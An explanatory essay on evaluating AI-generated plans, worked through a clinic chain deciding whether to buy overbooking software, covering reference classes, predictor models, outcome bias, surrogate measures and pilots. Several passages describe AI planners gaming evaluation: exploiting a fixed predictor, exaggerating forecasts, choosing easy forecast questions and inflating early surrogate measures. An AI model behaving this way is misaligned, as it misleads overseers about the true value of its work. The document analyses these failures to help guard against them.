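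Individual projects also varied widely, from 58% under budget to 176% over. The method seems to have corrected the average error without making any single project very predictable. A government with dozens of projects can use savings on some to cover overruns on others, but a clinic chain making one purchase can't. Flyvbjerg recommends that investors in that position use a budget that has an 80% or 90% chance of being enough.

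In *Reference class forecasting*, Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues reviewed 61 articles on the method. Several studies, including one of 420 building projects in Turkey, found it more accurate than conventional forecasts. Another study found it the most accurate method early in a project, but found that other statistical methods did better once the design was finished. In Iceland, a researcher saw no clear reason to adopt it for transport projects, perhaps because existing forecasts were already fairly good. The method therefore seems most useful when a plan is new and forecasts for similar plans have been poor, as is likely for the clinics.

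The review also describes a dispute about why projects go over budget. Flyvbjerg blames optimism and deliberate misrepresentation, while critics put more weight on complexity and honest error. Adding a standard percentage can correct the forecast in either case, but it doesn't reveal the cause. The clinics would learn more by asking other chains both how often their overbooking failed and why.

### Choosing the past cases

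The main objection to reference-class forecasting is that choosing the reference class requires judgement. The overbooking plan is a software project, a change to how clinics book patients and a plan written by AI, and these groups may have quite different success rates. Statisticians call this the reference class problem.

Cost forecasts have the same difficulty. Cantarelli and colleagues cite research in which IT projects exceeded their budgets by 73% on average. Applying that average to the clinics would raise their expected cost from $400,000 to $692,000. But many IT projects involve building a new system, while the clinics would be buying a finished product, possibly at a fixed price.

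Flyvbjerg says a reference class should be broad enough for meaningful statistics but narrow enough for a true comparison. Often no class meets both conditions. Suppose 60 of 200 software projects in health care reached their goals, and three of five overbooking projects did. The broad class gives a 30% chance of success, below the clinics' break-even point of 44%. The narrow class gives 60%, but with only five cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

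The managers could combine the two by starting with the broad rate and letting the closer cases move it:

P(success) = (w × 0.30 + 3) / (w + 5),

where w is the number of close cases that the broad rate is worth. If w is 10, the chance of success is 40% and the chain shouldn't buy. If w is 5, it is 45% and buying is just worthwhile. Nobody can look up the right value of w, so reasonable managers could disagree about the purchase even if they accept all the same facts. *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation*, a case study of one large public project, the Signalling Programme, makes the case that the method can be inaccurate even for the kind of project it was designed for.

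The managers can at least make it harder for anyone to pick a class of past cases that gives the answer they want. Someone with no stake in the purchase should choose the class before seeing the results, and should try two or three reasonable classes to see whether the decision changes. The planner shouldn't choose alone, because it could pick a handful of successes to support its forecast.

The reference class must also include abandoned projects. If Kahneman's team had counted only finished curricula, it would have missed the 40% chance of never finishing. The software vendor might name eight clinic chains that met their targets. If another 12 bought the software and gave up on it, the success rate is 40%, not 100%, and the clinics should not buy the software.

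## Using models to predict results in advance

A reference class records only how each past plan turned out. A predictor, a model that forecasts a new plan's results, can also learn from the details of past plans. If overbooking software worked at clinics with short waits and failed at the others, an overall success rate of 40% would not show this pattern, but a predictor trained on the plans and their results might find it.

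### Building and testing a predictor

1. Collect past proposals with known results.
2. Remove the results from the descriptions.
3. Choose a date, and use the proposals from before it to train a model, or put them in its prompt as examples.
4. Have the model forecast the results of proposals from after that date.
5. Compare its accuracy with people's and with simple rules, such as always predicting the most common result.

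The date of a result matters because a model that has already read about the result can recall it instead of predicting it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes how this can happen despite precautions. Models sometimes know about events after their official cut-off date, when their training data supposedly ends, and a web search limited to old pages can return pages that somebody has since updated. The choice of test cases can also mislead. A company that closes gets less press afterwards, so someone who writes test questions from later news will ask mostly about companies that survived.

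Even a little leakage can make a predictor look much better than it is. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model a leak as pulling the forecast a fraction w of the way towards the right answer. This cuts the forecast's Brier score by a share of

w(2 − w).

Suppose a model without information about the outcome would give a plan a 60% chance of success, and the plan failed. The squared error of that forecast is 0.36. If a partly memorized news story about the failure lowers the forecast to 30%, the squared error drops by three quarters, to 0.09, even though the forecast moved only halfway to zero.

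### Picking the better of two research ideas

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built to predict which of two AI research methods did better on most of the benchmarks in the conference paper that compared them. One pair, for example, might be two ways of getting a chatbot to break its safety rules. A language model wrote the descriptions of the methods, under instructions to leave out the results, and students checked the test pairs against the papers.

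The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 (trained it further) on the winners of 6,000 training pairs of ideas. They also gave it a search tool limited to papers from before June 1, 2024, the model's cut-off date. Each of the 1,585 test pairs included at least one idea published after that date.

| Test | Pairs | Predictor's accuracy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| All test pairs | 1,585 | 77.0% | About 52% for GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning |
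| Pairs that experts also judged | 45 | 64.4% | 48.9% for panels of five experts |
| Unpublished ideas | 33 | 63.6% | 50% for a coin toss |

Wen and colleagues describe the models without fine-tuning as no better than random guessing, but their scoring rule may hide some skill. Each model judged every pair in both orders, and the rule counted a changed answer as wrong. Random guessing would score 25% under this rule because a model would have to guess right twice, according to Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*. The large improvement from fine-tuning may therefore come partly from models answering more consistently across the two orders.

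The predictor's lead over the experts is less certain than the 77% figure. The predictor got 29 of the 45 pairs right and the expert panels got 22, but with so few pairs, the 95% ranges overlap, at about 50% to 77% for the predictor and 35% to 63% for the panels. The researchers also used the same test to identify the best expert on each topic, and those experts together got 60% right.

### Superficial cues and unpublished ideas

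Papers usually report that their new method wins, so a predictor could do well just by picking the newer idea. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found that accuracy was similar whether the newer idea in a pair had won or lost. The predictor slightly favoured longer descriptions, but adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas did not lead it to favour them.

To find other cues, they then asked a language model how the ideas the predictor preferred differed from those it rejected. One suggestion was that the preferred ideas used more advanced mathematics. For each of 289 cues, the researchers compared the predictor's accuracy on pairs in which the cue pointed to the winner with its accuracy on pairs in which it didn't. Accuracy averaged 81.3% in the first group and 68.5% in the second. They cleared a cue if accuracy in the second group stayed at 62% or more, and 255 cues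 passed.

That threshold is lenient, since a predictor could rely noticeably on a cue and still pass. The cues it failed on included complexity and specialisation, which a planner could easily add to a weak plan. But the predictor was 68.5% accurate when a cue didn't help, which suggests that no single cue explains most of its success.

Unpublished ideas are a better test because the predictor can't have read about their results. The ones used here came from an experiment by Si and colleagues in which researchers carried out human and AI ideas. The predictor compared each new idea with an existing method and was right in 21 of 33 cases (64%). The 95% range is about 47% to 78%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing, so the result could be luck. Always picking the existing method might also have done as well. It would have been right 67% of the time if the new idea won in only a third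 of the pairs.

The difference between 77% and 63.6% would matter to the clinics. Suppose that a predictor could sort single plans into good and bad, with the same accuracy a for both, and that 30% of plans are good. Then

P(good | favourable forecast) = 0.30a / (0.30a + 0.70(1 − a)).

If forecasts are 77% accurate, a plan with a favourable forecast has a 59% chance of being good, which is high enough to justify buying the software. If they are 63.6% accurate, the chance is 43%, just below the break-even point of 44%. Real pairwise predictors are less useful than this because they only rank one plan against another, as a debate does.

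Mule and colleagues tested how well this skill carries over to other research. They trained small models on pairs from public leaderboards for language tasks. The best model was right on 77.1% of new pairs from the same years as the training pairs. The highest score on the test set built by Wen's team was 67.5%. None of the trained models reached 50% on pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules. These scores were still well above the 25% expected from random guessing, but much of the skill did not transfer.

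Such predictors' explanations may not be useful either. One of the trained models sometimes based the explanation for its choice on an idea being more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates.

### Newer models and past results

Recent models can predict some results without fine-tuning. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had AI models propose 288 changes to machine-learning programs, then compared five models' forecasts with the actual results. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether a change would help or hurt in 82% of cases. Its forecasts accounted for 49% of the variation in results. All five models underestimated large effects.

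This test may be easier than judging a planner's proposals. In half the cases, the researchers had asked for changes that would make the programs worse, whereas a planner's proposals are all meant to help. Accuracy also depended heavily on the task. Opus 5.5's forecasts accounted for 94% of the variation in results on a task about toxic comments but only 39% on one about dog breeds, and a manager with a new kind of plan wouldn't know how accurate the forecasts would be.

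Giving a model the results of earlier experiments can improve its predictions more than switching to a better model. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 2,653 experiments in nine settings, such as training small language models or making a model produce text faster. They use "research world model" to mean a model that predicts the results of such experiments before anyone runs them. They put records of past experiments in the model's prompt, without retraining it, and measured how closely its ranking of new experiments correlated with the actual ranking.

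| Past results in the prompt | Average rank correlation without them | Average rank correlation with them |
|---|---|---|
| From the same setting | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| From four other settings | 0.63 | 0.73 |

The two rows cover different groups of settings, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. In one setting, the worst of 13 models given past results did better than the best model without them. Having Claude Opus 5 reason for longer raised its correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while giving it past results raised the correlation to 0.89 even with little reasoning.

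Even a small number of records can help. In another setting, 34 past results raised the correlation from 0.48 to 0.62. The clinic chain might gain more by asking other chains for their results than by paying for a stronger model. However, all 34 experiments tested changes to the same system and used the same measure of success, and other chains' records are unlikely to be so comparable.

Better predictions also led to better choices. When the model had to pick three of 16 experiments, past results from the same setting reduced by 58% on average the loss from missing the best experiment, and results from other settings reduced it by 52%.

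A predictor can do even better if it runs small pilot experiments first. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, gave a research agent 24 hours per task and had it choose among 15 possible changes at each step. Choosing at random gave an average score of 0.684. A predictor that only read the proposals raised this to 0.711, and one that also ran pilots raised it to 0.729, even though the pilots used some of the 24 hours. Trying every change in full and keeping the best would have given 0.748 if the extra trials had taken no time.

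### Designing experiments when feedback is quick

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured the related skill of choosing a series of experiments and learning from each result. On each of eight machine-learning tasks, a model or a human expert proposed experiments, and a separate AI agent coded and ran them. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one graphics processor. The researchers recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard.

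Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as compute-efficient as the best human attempts. At that rate, it would need about 17 hours of computing to match a result that took a person 40 hours of computing. The 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model was probably better than the experts, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

This doesn't mean that the model could judge a business plan 2.3 times as well as an expert. The researchers chose tasks with quick, reliable feedback, and scoring a result typically took less than ten minutes, so the model could find out if an idea failed and try another. The clinics would get only one result, after a year, when the $400,000 had already been spent.

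The benchmark also gave the model a clear measure of success. When the researchers withheld the scoring method and the scores in four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the human standard to 0.54, although four tasks are too few to rule out chance. The strongest experts were also more careful about noise. They first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that.

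Jaffe and Sherburn tested prediction separately, using 1,173 experiments from four of the tasks. Models read the description of an experiment and the scores of earlier ones in the same series, then predicted the new score. The researchers measured errors on a scale where 1 is the typical change between consecutive experiments. Repeating the last score gave an average error of 0.61. Because identical runs vary, even a perfect predictor would have had an error of at least 0.21. The models' average error was about halfway between these two figures.

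A model can design experiments very well and still make sizeable errors in predicting their results, because it can correct its mistakes as it goes. Even in the prediction test, models saw at least two earlier scores from the same series. The clinics have never tried overbooking, so they have no comparable earlier results.

### Few past cases in business and policy

AI researchers can run thousands of similar experiments, but most organisations can't. *Organizing LLM Inference for Aggregate Predictions from Behavioral Data* (2026) notes that companies often lack relevant results when a strategy is new or the market changes quickly. Live experiments can be slow, or impossible for decisions such as pricing.

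Even testing a predictor requires many cases. A chain of 20 clinics would need about 100 pairs of past plans with known results to have an 80% chance of showing that a predictor with 63.6% accuracy is better than a coin toss. The chain is unlikely to have bought scheduling software often enough to have that many.

A test with many questions may cover only a few cases. *No Note Is an Island* (2026) tests models on 40 questions about the effects of five policy changes on a crowdsourced fact-checking system. A model that misunderstands one of the changes could get several answers wrong for the same reason.

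*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) offers more encouraging evidence. Models read researchers' plans for economic studies and forecast the effects, and the test used only results released after the models' cut-off dates. The forecasts were much more accurate than assuming no effect or using the average effect from other papers. The models' stated ranges also contained the true result about as often as they should. However, the 3,068 effects tested came from only 39 papers, and effects from the same paper are often related. Such studies also measure an effect against a comparison group, which a company that buys software for every site doesn't have.

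### Records that leave out rejected plans

Nobody carries out rejected plans, so they produce no outcomes for a predictor to learn from. *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem in lending, where a platform sees how a loan turned out only at the interest rate it charged.

This can teach a predictor the wrong lesson. Suppose that the clinic chain has always rejected expensive plans unless someone had tried them at one site first. The real success rates, which nobody knows, are these:

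| Type of plan | Real success rate | In the chain's records? |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 40% | Yes |
| Expensive, with a trial | 60% | Yes |
| Expensive, without a trial | 20% | No |

If the records leave out the trials, a predictor will learn that expensive plans succeed 60% of the time. It will then give the overbooking software a 60% chance of success and an expected gain of $140,000. Without a trial, the real chance is 20%, and the chain should expect to lose $220,000. Testing the predictor on the chain's later purchases wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the managers would have rejected the same kind of plan in those years too.

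A milder version of this problem can occur even when nobody rejects a plan outright. Foster and colleagues judged research proposals by the best result each eventually led to. They acknowledge that earlier agents had put more work into proposals with good early scores, which gave those proposals more chances to succeed.

### When conditions change

A plan that worked before may fail somewhere else. In one case from Wang and colleagues, a simple statistical method predicted that a change to a training algorithm would help, because similar changes had mostly helped in other settings. The change made the model worse because that setting already used a good version of the algorithm. Overbooking could fail for a similar reason at a chain that already sends good reminders.

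A predictor's knowledge also goes out of date. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models on questions settled after the models' cut-off dates, so none could have memorised the answers. Relative to a human crowd, four did significantly better on the earlier questions than on the later ones. The researchers think this is because models know more about the period around their cut-off date. The clinics should therefore give more weight to a predictor's accuracy on recent plans than to its average over ten years.

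### Training the planner against the predictor

A predictor can also fail because the planner has learned which proposals the predictor scores highly. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* by training a planner to propose improvements to language models. Carrying out every proposal would have taken too many resources, so the planner's reward came mainly from a predictor with records of 100 real experiments.

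Early in training, the predictor ranked pairs of the planner's proposals correctly 72% of the time. When its records stayed fixed, its accuracy later fell to 37%, which is worse than chance, because the planner had moved towards proposals that the predictor overrated. For one family of models, the predictor predicted that a harmful change would help, and the share of proposals that included this change rose from 30% to 79%. With hindsight simulation, a planner could also move towards proposals that the simulation overrates.

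The researchers largely fixed the problem by pausing several times during training to carry out the proposals that the predictor rated highest and add the real results to its records. The predictor's accuracy then stayed at 61% or more, and the share of proposals with the harmful change fell to 8%. With the same number of real experiments, trying the top-rated proposals led to an average improvement of 17.1 on their scale, compared with 10.8 for a random selection. Errors in rating the top proposals do the most harm because training is about to reinforce those proposals.

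The clinics would have to wait a year for each such correction. Until then, they should hide the predictor's scores from the planner and use them only to compare finished plans. Even without further training, a planner that repeatedly revises its plan using the scores may produce one that the predictor overrates.

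## Learning from outcomes that come late and noisy

At the end of the year, the clinics will have only one result from the overbooking plan. They will learn very little from it about how good their planner is, because good and poor planners both produce some plans that work and some that fail.

### How many plans it takes to judge a planner

Suppose an ordinary planner's plans succeed 50% of the time and a better planner's succeed 60% of the time, and the managers don't know which kind they have. A success is 0.60/0.50 = 1.2 times as likely with the better planner. If the managers start at even odds, one success moves them only to 1.2 to 1, or about 55%. Each failure multiplies the odds by 0.40/0.50 = 0.8, which slightly more than cancels a success. Even six successes in ten plans, exactly the better planner's rate, leave the odds at

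1.2⁶ × 0.8⁴ ≈ 1.22 to 1.

An ordinary planner would do at least that well 38% of the time.

To show that a success rate p₁ differs from a known rate p₀, the managers need about this many finished plans:

n = [(1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference (the power) at 80%.

| Planner's true success rate | Finished plans needed to tell it from 50% |
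|---|---|
| 60% or 40% | 194 |
| 70% or 30% | 47 |
| 80% or 20% | 20 |

At four plans a year, the chain would need more than 48 years to collect 194 plans. To compare two planners whose success rates are both unknown, it would need nearly 390 plans from each. The chain can detect a terrible planner from its results fairly soon, but a slightly poor one could go unnoticed for decades.

### Why the real number is higher

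The formula assumes that each result reflects the planner's work. Suppose staff carry out 30% of plans badly, and those plans succeed 30% of the time whoever wrote them. The two planners' success rates are then 51% and 44%, and the number of plans needed doubles to about 400.

It also assumes that the results are independent. If a bad flu winter ruins five plans at once, the failures share a cause, so the chain can't count them as five separate pieces of evidence about its planner. Nor does carrying out one plan at 20 clinics give the chain 20 separate results about the planner. Bowkis and colleagues give a similar warning about safety research, where ten papers that each suggest a model is safe are much less reassuring if they all rely on the same doubtful theory.

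Since nobody carries out rejected plans, the chain can't tell from its records how many good ones its reviewers turned down. It could estimate this by trying a random sample of the cheap plans they narrowly reject, though it would have to pay for some failures.

An AI planner may also be replaced before the outcomes of its plans are known. Bowkis and colleagues describe AI development as a series of agents, each eventually replaced by a successor, and cite system cards for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 that Anthropic published two months apart. A chain that always used the latest model could change planners several times before the overbooking result arrived. The result would still help it judge things that last longer than a model, such as the practice of overbooking and the managers' own forecasts.

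### Judging a decision by its result

With so few results, people can easily read too much into each one. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) tested whether people judge decisions by their results even when they know everything the decision-maker knew.

In the first of Baron and Hershey's five experiments, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain that stopped him working. A bypass operation would relieve it and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead. The students gave this decision an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the risk was the same in both versions. The last eight students were asked whether the result should count. Seven said no,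 but they too had rated decisions higher when the result was good.

The second experiment, with 41 students, tested one possible explanation for the effect, that a death draws attention to the arguments against operating. The results supported the explanation for physicians' decisions about surgery but not for patients' decisions or for medical tests, so the explanation can account for only part of the effect.

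The third used gambles, so that nobody could suspect that the decision-maker had extra information. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, 40 students rated the choice to gamble at 7.5 on average if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They also rated the choice to take the $200 higher if the gamble would have lost (15.1) than if it would have won (9.3). The clinics' managers might similarly feel wiser about rejecting a plan after hearing that it failed at another chain.

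In the fourth experiment, students also predicted how competent each physician would be in future. The physicians did not perform the operations themselves, so a death was not evidence of poor surgical skill. Among students who said the result shouldn't affect the prediction, a good result still raised their predictions by 3.4 points on a scale from 0 to 100. That is a small effect, but managers make the same kind of judgement when they decide whether to keep using a planner.

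In the fifth, 111 students imagined that a classmate was choosing decks of cards for both of them, and that each would get $20 for a red card. One deck was half red, and the other had an unknown mix. In two versions, the classmate drew from the unknown deck and then switched to the half-red one, winning both draws in one version and losing both in the other. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the unknown deck has fewer red cards, but not after a red one. The classmate who lost both draws had therefore made the better decision. Yet after two wins, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose for them and one became less willing. After two losses, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

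These samples were small, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the bypass case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, 2023). They rated the decision 1.78 on average after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Most thought the result should count, but among the 44 who didn't, the averages were still 1.71 and 0.96. Neither study had a group that rated the decision without knowing the result, so it isn't clear whether success raises ratings, failure lowers them, or both.

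### When a result is fair evidence

Baron and Hershey accept that results can be informative. A result can reveal something about a decision if the person judging it doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, especially if the decision-maker has a reason to mislead them. It can also improve estimates for similar decisions later when the odds aren't already known. For example, drawing cards from a deck of unknown makeup gradually shows how many are red.

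An AI's plan often meets these conditions. Suppose the planner gives the software an 80% chance of success, and the managers think it equally likely that the forecast is sound or that the planner exaggerated and the real chance is 40%. If the plan fails, the probability that the planner exaggerated is

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 75%.

One failure is much more informative here than in the earlier comparison, because the two possibilities are much further apart. A second, independent failure after another 80% forecast would raise the figure to 90%. But if the managers knew that the chance was 40% and bought the software anyway, the failure would add nothing to the case against their decision, because they could have seen beforehand that the expected value was negative.

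### What to write down when accepting a plan

When a decision turns out badly, Baron and Hershey suggest analysing it again from the decision-maker's viewpoint at the time. That viewpoint is hard to remember accurately once the outcome is known. They cite a 1975 experiment by Baruch Fischhoff in which people who knew how an event had ended overestimated how likely that ending had seemed to people who didn't know. The managers should therefore record their own forecasts and the planner's before they sign the contract.

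Each prediction needs a date, a probability and a result that anyone could check. These are some possible entries, with invented results:

| Deadline | Prediction | Planner | Managers | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 2 | The software is running at all 20 clinics | 90% | 60% | No |
| Month 3 | Fewer than 20% of patients who must wait because of a double booking leave | 80% | 70% | Yes |
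| Month 6 | Waste is 14% or lower | 85% | 50% | No |
| Month 12 | Waste is 10% or lower | 80% | 40% | No |

The exact wording of a question can change its answer. Dai and colleagues compared questions that different models had written about the same event. When two questions were very similar and both set a numerical threshold, the thresholds differed in 84% of cases and the answers in 24%. Some questions had no clear answer, including about 5% of those from the best model.

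The managers should also agree on warning signs and stopping conditions, because people who have just spent $400,000 may find reasons to carry on. For example, they could meet to review the plan if more than 20% of the waiting patients leave in any month. The right stopping point depends on how much money the chain can still recover. In the earlier calculation, the software fails to cover its price if more than 28% of these patients leave, so 28% is a sensible limit while the chain can still cancel for a full refund. Once the chain can't recover any of the money, the price no longer matters, and the limit rises to 50%, above which double-booking loses more visits than it recovers.

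### Scoring the forecasts

The managers can compare the two sets of forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared error (lower is better). For the table above, the scores are

planner: (0.90² + 0.20² + 0.85² + 0.80²) / 4 ≈ 0.55

managers: (0.60² + 0.30² + 0.50² + 0.40²) / 4 ≈ 0.22

Always answering 50% would earn 0.25. The planner did far worse than that because it was confident and usually wrong.

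The score rewards honest forecasts. If an event's real probability is q and the forecaster reports p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first term doesn't depend on the forecast, and the second is smallest when p equals q. Exaggerating therefore makes the expected score worse, at least if the planner can't influence the event or how people measure it.

Forecasts can also be informative sooner than a count of successes. Suppose the planner gives every event either an 80% or a 20% chance and is right about those chances. Its average score would be 0.16, and about 56 independent forecasts would give an 80% chance of showing that this is better than 0.25. At four forecasts per plan, that is 14 plans, but the real number would be higher because forecasts about the same plan tend to fail together. For example, a late installation could have caused both misses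 on waste in the table. The managers should also choose the questions themselves, since a planner that chose its own could earn an excellent score with easy predictions, such as that the clinics will still be open next month.

### Early measures that stand in for late ones

A surrogate is an early measure that gives some evidence about the final result. Doctors use tumour size as a surrogate for survival, for example. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how to combine several surrogates into one forecast. Surrogates are real measurements, unlike the invented outcomes in hindsight simulation.

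Their method uses two sets of data. A recent experiment shows how a treatment changed the surrogates, but its long-term results don't exist yet. Older records contain both the surrogates and the long-term outcome. From the older records, a researcher estimates

surrogate index = E[Y | S, X],

which is the expected long-term outcome Y for people with surrogates S and starting characteristics X. The estimated long-term effect is the difference in the average index between the treated and untreated groups.

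Suppose that, in other clinic chains' records, each percentage point fewer empty slots in the first six weeks went with $112,500 more income over the year, and each extra point of waiting patients who left went with $30,000 less. If a trial of the software cuts empty slots by six points and raises the share who leave by ten, the predicted gain is

6 × $112,500 − 10 × $30,000 = $375,000,

which is less than the software costs. Someone who looked only at empty slots would have predicted $675,000.

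The method needs a fair comparison between treated and untreated groups, plus two strong assumptions. The surrogacy assumption is that once we know the surrogates and starting characteristics, knowing who received the treatment gives no further information about the outcome. It fails if overbooking damages the clinics' reputation in a way that neither early measure picks up. The comparability assumption is that surrogates predict the outcome the same way in both data sets. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) describes both assumptions as requiring a relationship to stay the same, first between treated and untreated groups and then between short and long experiments. Athey and colleagues prove that we can't test these assumptions with the two data sets alone.

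They tested the method on a job-training programme in Riverside, California, that began in the 1980s and whose results they already knew. Over nine years, the programme had raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points. They set Riverside's long-term results aside and used records from three other places to learn how early employment, earnings and welfare payments predicted later employment.

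| Data used from Riverside | Estimate if the early effect simply continued | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| First 3 months | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| First 18 months | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| First 3 years | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

The index was far too low after three months but close to the true effect after 18 months, when the simpler estimate was nearly twice as high. Athey and colleagues could tell that 18 months was long enough because they had the nine-year results. They propose building a library of surrogates that have worked in past studies, but the clinics would have no such library for overbooking.

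### How often early results mislead

Online companies have much more experience with this problem. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most thought that early and late effects are rarely opposite in direction, though they agreed that systematic public evidence is scarce. Teams usually stop trials with clearly bad early results, so there is less evidence on whether early signs of harm are reliable.

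*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) reports that, in 200 tests at Netflix, an index based on two weeks of data led to the same launch decision as two months of data about 95% of the time. Netflix launched 79% of the changes that the index favoured, but the index identified only 65% of all launches. If these figures all describe the same comparison, only about one test in ten led to a launch. The 95% agreement is then less impressive than it sounds, because a rule of never launching anything would have agreed with the two-month decisions about 90% of the time.

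The exceptions Sigerson and colleagues list are worrying for the clinics. Some games raise more money at first by charging players aggressively, then lose it as players leave. When Facebook stopped using some measures of content quality for a random group of users, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. Overbooking could follow the same pattern if it fills slots now and drives patients away later.

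### How a planner could exploit an early measure

A surrogate that predicted the outcome in the past can stop predicting it once a planner aims at the surrogate. Athey and colleagues give the example of advertising, where people who clicked on past advertisements were probably more likely to buy if those advertisements were informative. A misleading advertisement can attract just as many clicks without making anyone want the product. Sigerson and colleagues similarly describe a company that finds that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60, and then sends users a notification every seven days.

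If the clinics judged the planner by empty slots after six weeks, it could recommend that receptionists phone every patient during those six weeks only, or that the clinics double-book so heavily that hardly any slot stayed empty. Either would improve the six-week figure without bringing the lasting benefit that such an improvement used to predict.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025) distinguishes cases by what happens to the real goal as someone selects for ever higher values of a measure. In the best case, the goal also rises to its maximum. In the "strong" case, the goal's expected value falls to its minimum.

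Using several surrogates makes them harder to exploit. Athey and colleagues suggest measuring time spent on the seller's website as well as clicks, since a misleading advertisement is less likely to raise both. The clinics could track how many patients leave and how many book again, and avoid telling the planner which early measures they will use. They should also keep comparing the early measures with full-year results. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that even a few long experiments are valuable for this.

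### Buying in stages

The managers can also get early evidence by buying the software for a few clinics first. Suppose they give the plan a 40% chance of success. Buying it for all 20 clinics has an expected value of

0.40 × $900,000 − $400,000 = −$40,000,

so without more information they should reject it.

Now suppose they can run a pilot that costs $40,000 on top of the full price and is right 80% of the time, whether the plan is good or bad. They buy the software only if the pilot is favourable.

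| Plan | Pilot | Chance | Gain or loss after the decision | Contribution to expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Favourable | 0.40 × 0.80 = 32% | $500,000 | $160,000 |
| Bad | Favourable | 0.60 × 0.20 = 12% | −$400,000 | −$48,000 |
| Good | Unfavourable | 0.40 × 0.20 = 8% | $0 | $0 |
| Bad | Unfavourable | 0.60 × 0.80 = 48% | $0 | $0 |

The total is $112,000, or $72,000 after paying for the pilot. The plan wasn't worth buying outright, but the pilot makes it worth trying because the chain can now stop in most of the cases where the plan would fail. A favourable pilot raises the chance of success from 40% to 32/44, or about 73%.

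The pilot doesn't have to be very accurate. If it is right a share a of the time, the expected value of the whole course is

$440,000 × a − $280,000,

which is positive when a is above about 64%. Delay matters more than it may seem, however. If the software can earn its $900,000 only during a fixed 12-month period, a three-month pilot could cost a good plan a quarter of that gain. The expected value then drops from $72,000 to zero.

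The managers should set the pass mark before the pilot begins and choose the clinics at random. They can then compare the pilot clinics with those still waiting for the software, so if text reminders start everywhere that spring, the managers won't credit the software with the reminders' effect. If the pilot goes well, the chain could expand to eight clinics before paying for all 20, provided the vendor will sell the software in stages.

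### When pilots mislead or are impossible

A pilot at one or two clinics may be less accurate than the number of appointments suggests. Appointments at the same clinic share receptionists, doctors and a neighbourhood. If the correlation between their results is ρ, m appointments at one clinic provide about as much information as

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.02, 1,000 appointments count as about 48, and 10,000 count as about 50. Adding clinics therefore helps much more than extending the pilot at one clinic, unless the aim is to detect slow effects.

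Early enthusiasm can also fade. Sigerson and colleagues cite a change at Pinterest that raised the number of daily users by 7% at first, but by only 2.5% later. Other effects grow. On the music service Pandora, changing the number of advertisements could have more than twice as large an effect after a year as after two months. A six-week pilot at the clinics might observe the receptionists when they are most cooperative and end before dissatisfied patients have found another doctor.

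The people in a pilot may be unusual too. A short pilot would include too many patients who visit often, just as short online tests include too many frequent users. If the chain picks its best-managed clinics for the pilot, the results may not carry over to the others. If staff keep adjusting the booking limits during the pilot, the managers will have tested a series of plans and may not know which one produced the result.

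Some plans, such as a merger, can't be tried on a small scale. Others can, but a pilot may reveal a new product to rivals or give its result too late for the decision. In other cases, the first failure could do too much damage. Bowkis and colleagues point out that developers can't safely put an advanced AI system in a position to cause serious harm just to see whether it does. Developers can try their safety methods on weaker models instead, but methods that work on those models may fail on more capable ones.
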